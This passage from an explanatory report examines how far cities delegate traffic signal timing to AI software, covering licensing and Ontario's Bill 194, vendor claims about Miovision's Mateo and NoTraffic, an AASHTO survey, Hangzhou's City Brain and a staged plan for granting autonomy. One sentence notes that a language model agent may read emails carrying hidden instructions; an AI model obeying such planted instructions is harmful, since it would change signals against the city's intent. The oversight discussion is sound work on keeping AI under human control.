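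The manual makes documenting that judgment optional, but a city would be unwise to skip it, since the defense in *Weiss v. Fote* depends on showing that somebody studied the plan. The manual's 2009 edition also advised agencies to keep a record of all timing changes and to let only authorized people make them. That advice would be hard to apply literally to software that changes a split every 90 seconds, although the software can log each change. It makes more sense as a rule about the stored settings, including the limits.

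FHWA promoted adaptive control to the states in the early 2010s, so it evidently doesn't think a person must approve each signal change. Federal rules do require a systems engineering analysis, before purchase, of any intelligent transportation project that uses money from the Highway Trust Fund. The analysis must cover the requirements, the alternatives, each agency's responsibilities, and the procedures and resources needed to run the system. An agency that assessed those resources carefully would learn at that stage whether it had anyone who could operate the software.

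State licensing laws also make a named person answerable, because states generally reserve engineering work for licensed engineers or people working under one who has "responsible charge", meaning direct control and supervision. Exemptions for government staff vary. Oregon's engineering board interpreted its authority broadly when it fined Mats Järlström, who had no engineering license, $500 for publicly criticizing the standard formula for yellow lights, proposing his own and describing himself as an engineer. In 2018 a federal court ruled that the board had violated his right to free speech. The ruling let him discuss the formula, but it didn't give unlicensed people authority to set a city's yellow lights.

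In adaptive control, the licensed engineer works mainly on the limits and the fixed intervals, and it should be clear who that engineer is. On Highway 68, for example, Miovision set the limits with input from Caltrans, so if a crash led to a complaint, California's licensing board could reasonably ask which engineer had responsible charge of them. Neither the manual nor the usual licensing rules would require that engineer to approve the thousands of splits that followed.

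### Ontario

In November 2024, Ontario passed Bill 194, which includes the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act. The Act requires public bodies that use AI to disclose the use, put a designated person in charge of oversight, and keep records of how they manage the risks, according to *Leveraging AI in Transportation Engineering*, a white paper for the Canadian arm of the Institute of Transportation Engineers (Kostyniuk, 2025). These duties also cover AI that a consultant uses on a public body's behalf. As of June 2025, when Kostyniuk wrote, the government had not yet brought the main provisions into force.

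Kostyniuk calls human review "non-negotiable" and says that staff must document it. This goes further than the Act, which leaves much of the detail to regulations, including which bodies and uses it covers. If the regulations require a named engineer to oversee the whole system, a city could comply by publishing a notice about its adaptive signals, recording their limits and known risks, and giving that engineer the power to switch the software off. If they require review of each output, adaptive control becomes impossible. Toronto has used SCOOT since the 1990s, so such a rule could outlaw an established practice if the province counted SCOOT as AI.

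Some Ontario municipalities have already written stricter policies. Kostyniuk describes one from Chatham-Kent that forbids staff to accept AI output without checking it and bans AI for decisions that affect individuals. Red lights affect individuals, so the municipality would need to exempt signals or explain why the policy doesn't apply to them. Ottawa's guide prohibits AI decisions without human review, but it covers only generative AI, so it would apply to a language model agent such as Mateo but not to a conventional adaptive system.

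Kostyniuk advises engineers to treat AI like a junior colleague who has no professional stamp and whose drafts a senior engineer always reads. The engineer who signs the work remains responsible for it. The advice suits a tool like Signal Optimizer, which produces a draft that somebody can read, but not an adaptive signal, because the senior engineer never sees most of what the signal does and can answer only for the instructions it was given.

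Bill 194 creates no private duty of care, so residents can't sue a public body solely for breaking it. They can still use Ontario's older road law, which requires municipalities to keep their roads in a reasonable state of repair. Under its maintenance standards, a timing error that stops people from getting through an intersection safely is a defect, as are conflicting greens. Once a municipality knows of the error, or ought to know, it must send someone to fix it as soon as practicable. The standards make no exception for errors that software introduced without anyone's approval.

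## How do buyers' trust and technical maturity decide how much is delegated?

The law leaves most cities free to let software change their signals, so how far they go depends largely on whether the software is reliable and whether its buyers trust it. Kurtis McBride, Miovision's chief executive, said on the Royal Bank of Canada's podcast *Street Smarts* (2026) that the company's agent, Mateo, could "in theory" deploy a change, but that Miovision had "so far" kept a human in the loop. He said Mateo could find, diagnose and fix a problem without human intervention as the technology matures and the market gets more comfortable.

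The two conditions need different remedies. If Mateo makes too many mistakes, Miovision has to improve it. If engineers are turning down good advice, a better model may not change their minds. They need evidence or a safe way to try the software.

### Telling mistrust from unreliability

A city can compare the share of proposals its engineers refuse with the share that are wrong. Suppose engineers refuse 40 proposals out of 100. If a later check finds that 35 of those 40 were wrong, the software is unreliable and the engineers are right to be careful. If only five of the 40 were wrong, the engineers don't trust it enough. If they refused only two of the 100 when 30 were wrong, they trust it too much.

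An easier test than checking refused proposals is to give two groups of engineers the same timing plans, telling one group that a colleague drafted them and the other that software did. If the first group rejects 15 percent and the second 40 percent, the label accounts for the difference. Some of that extra caution may be reasonable if the software has made more mistakes than colleagues do, so the city still needs to know the software's error rate.

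Refusal rates also leave out people who never open the software. During Mateo's test phase, McBride told MobileSyrup that some people used it "every day, all day, for everything they do", while others were too nervous to try it. Some customers had never used any language model. He gave no numbers, so the size of the nervous group is unknown. Their reluctance probably reflects unfamiliarity more than bad experience, since they hadn't seen Mateo make a mistake.

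Even a reliable program that everyone trusts still needs the city to set its priorities, as McBride acknowledged to RBC.

### Which explanation suits the vendor?

*Breaking Down the Barriers to AI Adoption in Traffic Engineering* (McBride, 2026), a post on Miovision's website, argues that the technology is ready and that agencies hold back because of a "trust gap". This diagnosis is convenient for Miovision because it implies that the product works and that the remaining problem is one that Mateo's links to its source data are meant to solve.

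A vendor can also gain from calling the technology immature. This claim explains a disappointing pilot, helps sell the next version, and gives the vendor a reason to leave the final decision, and much of the blame, with the customer. In the same post, McBride writes that engineers who use AI are responsible for both the timing change and the decision to trust the tool.

To illustrate the importance of trust, McBride compares a tool that is right 95 percent of the time but can't show how it reached its answers with one that is right 85 percent of the time and provides a trail back to the data. He considers the second more useful to a public agency. Over 100 diagnoses, the first makes 5 mistakes and the second makes 15. If engineers can't catch any of the first tool's mistakes, they have to catch more than two-thirds of the second's to end up with fewer errors. That may be possible with a good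 audit trail. If nobody reviews the output, however, the second tool leaves three times as many mistakes. McBride's argument therefore supports keeping an engineer's approval, and it would no longer apply if Mateo began to act alone.

Miovision's position on that is unsettled. In its March post, the company says Mateo can't log into controllers or change signal timing, which answers the earlier question about write access, at least for that date. It also calls a human in the loop "mandatory" and the principle "non-negotiable". On the podcast six weeks later, the arrangement was said to hold "so far". Traffic Technology Today's introduction to a June video interview with McBride promotes Mateo's speed and doesn't mention acting without approval. A city that wants the sign-off to be permanent should require it in the contract.

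### What the AASHTO survey found

McBride bases the trust gap on a survey by the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which represents the state transportation departments. AASHTO's own dashboard counts 76 responses from 51 departments. AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Survey Reviews Impact of AI on Operations* gives the main challenges and risks that respondents chose:

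| Challenge or risk | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Data quality and availability | 76% |
| Security | 69.3% |
| Reliability | 61.3% |
| Lack of a skilled workforce | 56% |
| Implementation costs | 47% |

Trust isn't among them. McBride says he found it by reading between the lines. In his own list of four barriers, he changes "reliability" to "reliability and defensibility" and leaves out cost, which a vendor could do something about. He has a point when he argues that agencies have plenty of data but can't tell which of it is right. But an engineer who doubts a faulty detector's counts is responding to a technical problem, and the top three answers read more naturally as doubts about the technology than as a lack of confidence in technology that works.

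The survey covered AI in all kinds of road operations, including crash detection, not just signal control. Some departments answered more than once, so the percentages aren't shares of agencies. McBride also reports that 27.9 percent of agencies use generative AI, but no whole number of the 51 departments or 76 responses gives that percentage. It may instead be a share of all the tools that respondents named, in which case more than 27.9 percent of agencies could be using generative AI.

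AASHTO ran the survey in the first half of 2025, according to NOCoE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025), a report on a June 2025 meeting of 43 people from 28 agencies that manage road traffic. Miovision first previewed Mateo in August 2025, after the survey, so the answers don't reflect agencies' views of it.

The meeting's polls point to inexperience with AI, a separate problem from mistrust or unreliability. Fifteen of 20 respondents said their organization offered no AI training, and only two of 29 described themselves as professionals who were already implementing AI. An agency with so little training and experience can't easily judge whether a product is reliable. Kyle Nelson of Michigan's transportation department told the meeting that AI output has to be reviewed by an expert in the subject, not by someone who merely looks it over and rubber-stamps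 it. He also wanted rigorous testing before deployment, and warned that a model trained on Michigan data might not work as well in Nevada.

Some agencies keep a person in charge whatever the error rate. Darran Anderson of the Texas Department of Transportation told the AASHTO meeting that "humans make the final decisions" is a fundamental requirement, according to AASHTO Journal. His department is otherwise enthusiastic about AI. In Austin, AI software watches all the traffic cameras at once and finds crashes, and people decide what to do. Anderson credited the software with cutting the response time to crashes by 5 to 11 minutes.

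### Autonomy already has buyers

Many other agencies have bought software that changes signals without anyone approving each change. NoTraffic (2026), which sells such a system, announced on March 24 that it had raised $90 million from investors led by PSG Equity. SiliconANGLE's *With $90M in funding, NoTraffic will use AI to end gridlock* (2026) calls the platform autonomous and quotes chief executive Tal Kreisler describing a local algorithm that adjusts signal timing in real time.

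In practice, this is closer to supervised autonomy. Agencies set the policies the software follows, and NoTraffic's operations center monitors the equipment around the clock and sends software updates. Some of the people watching the signals therefore work for the vendor, so an agency should find out whether they watch for long waits on side streets or only for broken cameras.

Revenue and customer numbers are more direct evidence of demand than the $90 million, which shows what investors expect agencies to buy. NoTraffic claims hundreds of agencies as customers in more than 40 US states and Canada, and expected to reach one in ten agencies by mid-2026. The Israeli business daily Globes' *החברה הישראלית שמשחררת פקקי תנועה בארה"ב בגיוס ענק* cites industry estimates of $30 million to $50 million in annual revenue. Even with only 200 customers, that would average $150,000 to $250,000 per agency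 each year, which suggests that a typical customer uses its system at a limited number of intersections. Globes reports that most cities start with some of their intersections and add more if they are satisfied.

Other public bodies are making similar purchases. Israel's national roads company has deployed AI-based adaptive signals. The Jerusalem Post's *Netivei Israel deploys artificial intelligence based adaptive traffic lights* reports an average saving of 25 seconds per vehicle at 25 sampled junctions. Miovision's adaptive signals on Highway 68 are another example.

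### Why adaptive control is easier to accept

Miovision hasn't offered agencies the option of letting Mateo deploy timing plans, so nobody knows how many would refuse it. An agency could reasonably refuse even if it accepts adaptive control.

One reason is how long a mistake lasts. If SCOOT moves a phase change by 4 seconds in the wrong direction, it can correct the error in the next cycle. An afternoon timing plan that is wrong by 4 seconds repeats the error every cycle. If the plan runs for three hours each weekday with 90-second cycles, that is 120 times a day, or about 30,000 times a year, unless someone notices.

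Adaptive systems are also easier to test than language models. Engineers can replay a recorded afternoon through a conventional program and get the same timings each time, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same question. It may also process emails from strangers, which could contain hidden instructions. Mott MacDonald's *How artificial intelligence is transforming transportation in Canada* notes that simpler kinds of AI, such as expert systems, have supported transportation decisions for decades, while generative AI draws on larger and less structured bodies of information. Adaptive signals have also been used on streets for decades, while Sabir and colleagues found no street tests of language models that control signals.

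How an agency buys the software also affects how much it delegates. A federally funded adaptive project needs a systems engineering analysis, which has to cover who will run the system. Mateo is part of a platform that customers may already have. If Miovision later updated Mateo to control signals, an agency could acquire an autonomous system without deciding to buy one.

These reasons don't justify every refusal. Some agencies already run adaptive systems that they call black boxes. If a language model could move at most 4 seconds between phases, with a filter to enforce that limit and an automatic rollback the next day, one bad change would do little harm. An agency that ran an adaptive system such as SCOOT but refused this would probably be reacting to the unfamiliar technology more than to the risk.

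### Hangzhou's City Brain

Hangzhou, China, delegated signal control early and on a large scale. Its City Brain, which Alibaba developed with the local government, manages traffic using data from cameras and other sources. In a UN-Habitat publication (2026), one of City Brain's founders says it launched in 2016 and that nearly twenty institutions and companies took part.

By late 2017, China Daily was reporting that Alibaba's algorithms managed traffic signals and that traffic in the Xiaoshan district had sped up by 11 percent since September 2016. In September 2018, eHangzhou's *Hangzhou to unlock door for smart traffic management* (2018), on the city's official website, said that the wider system would go into use by the end of the year. China Daily's *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (2018) describes a field test that October, in which an ambulance passed 21 traffic lights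 in about 14 minutes on a route that normally took nearly half an hour. By April 2020, according to eHangzhou's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020), the system was turning lights red or green based on current road conditions.

The system may have begun by advising the traffic police and then earned control of the signals, but these accounts don't document that. They don't give a date when officers stopped approving changes, or any test that the software had to pass first. *City brain*, a 2019 paper on the platform, describes its scope as running from cognition and optimization to decision-making and finally "intervention", but that list of functions doesn't show who approved changes at different times. People kept some control, since the Hangzhou software that Jin and colleagues described in 2021 recommended changes to an adaptive system's limits with a human in the loop.

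Accounts differ on the number of signals. eHangzhou counts 104 in Xiaoshan, while Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* gives 128 intersections in Hangzhou. *Alibaba's 'City Brain' is slashing congestion in its hometown*, a blog post by suriyus (2019) that appears to copy a news report, puts the total at more than 1,000. Only the first figure comes from the city, but all three could be right for different dates and areas.

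The best-known result is a 15 percent increase in traffic speed. eHangzhou attributes it to the 104 signals in Xiaoshan. Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain* reports it for roads in that district with automated signal control, where it says the average trip became 3 minutes shorter. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), an academic paper, extends the figure to traffic in the whole city but credits it to Alibaba, so the paper isn't independent confirmation. None of these accounts compares the roads with similar ones that City Brain didn't control, or describes the signal timings that the system replaced.

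Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* reports that Hangzhou fell from fifth to 57th in a ranking of China's most congested cities between 2016 and 2018, and gives City Brain much of the credit. The ranking also depends on congestion in other cities and on other changes in Hangzhou over those two years. Hangzhou's use of City Brain shows that a large city was willing to let software run its signals. It provides little evidence of how much traffic improved as a result, and none about whether the software did better than it would have if officers had to approve its proposals.

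### Delegating in stages

A city can gather better evidence by giving software more authority one stage at a time. The measures below would show whether to move to the next stage or return to an earlier one.

| Stage | Reason to move up | Reason to move back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | No proposals that break a safety rule, and few that engineers would reject as wrong | Late decisions, or bad ones when a detector fails |
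| Approval of every change | Low rejection rate, and rollbacks no more common than for engineers' own plans | More rejections for errors, or reviewers who miss planted mistakes |
| Automatic deployment of small, reversible changes | Rollbacks no more common than under approval, with no rise in near misses or pedestrian delay | A change outside the limits, or a rollback that fails |
| Supervised autonomy | None, since this is the last stage | More near misses, longer waits for pedestrians or side streets, or the loss of staff who can override it |

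In shadow mode, a city mostly learns how often the software makes serious mistakes. If the software makes none in n proposals, the city can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 1 percent after 300 proposals without a serious mistake, and about 0.1 percent after 3,000. A city that received 38 proposals a week would need about eight weeks to reach 300 and a year and a half to reach 3,000.

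Cities could collect these records faster by sharing results. Ten similar cities using the same software could collect 3,000 proposals in eight weeks. FHWA's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Center of Excellence (AI COE)* (2026) announces a national center that will offer trusted models, datasets and procurement resources. The center could plausibly collect such records too. Nelson's warning about Michigan and Nevada would still apply, so each city should run its own shorter test.

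A test site can be a step between shadow mode and ordinary streets. *LEOTEK tests AI traffic signals in Georgia smart city* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the signal maker LEOTEK is testing an AI system under live traffic at a city-owned site in Peachtree Corners, which connects to public roads that carry more than 14,000 vehicles a day.

When engineers must approve every change, they should record why they reject one, because a wrong crosswalk time counts against the software but an engineer's preference for a 110-second cycle doesn't. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the plans are excellent or that nobody is reading them. Planting a few known mistakes would show whether engineers are checking the plans.

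The rollback rate also needs to be compared with the rate for engineers' own retimings. Boston reversed about a third of the Google recommendations it tried, which sounds too high for automatic deployment, but engineers' changes might fail just as often. The comparison would need large samples, because with 100 changes in each group and a failure rate of about a third, a difference of less than 13 percentage points could easily be chance.

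At first, software should automatically shift no more than 4 seconds of green at a time, and only where queues don't reach the next signal. An engineer should still set crossing times and clearance intervals. The city needs to limit the total change from the last approved plan, because ten 4-second shifts in the same direction add up to 40 seconds. If the software keeps reaching that limit, an engineer should look at the intersection.

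Crashes are too rare to guide these decisions. If an intersection has four crashes a year and a new system raises that to five, the city would need about 36 years of data before the change and 36 after it to distinguish the increase from chance. Near misses, also called conflicts, are much more common. The city could detect a rise from 20 a week to 25 with about seven weeks of data before the change and seven after it.

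Near misses are an imperfect predictor of crashes, however, and the company that sells the signal software may also sell the cameras that count near misses. McBride told RBC that Miovision doesn't store video, only data such as whether an object was a car or a pedestrian. That protects privacy, but it also prevents engineers from checking later whether a recorded near miss was real. The city could make its own recordings for a few days before and after each change in the software's authority and have someone count the near misses by hand.

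Average pedestrian delay can hide very long waits. If nine people wait 20 seconds and one waits two minutes, the average is only 30 seconds. The city should therefore track the longest waits at each crosswalk separately, since an improvement at a busy crosswalk can outweigh a much longer wait at a quiet one nearby. It should do the same for drivers on side streets.

A major update should return the software to shadow mode, at least briefly, whatever stage it has reached, because its track record comes from the old version. Such updates could be frequent. NoTraffic updates its systems remotely, and MobileSyrup reports that Miovision's Mateo sends each question to the language model that handles that type best, so a supplier's new model could change Mateo's behavior even if Miovision changed nothing else. Cities should require notice of these updates and the right to delay them.

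A city doesn't have to reach the last stage. If its engineers have time to read every plan, requiring their approval may be the best permanent arrangement.
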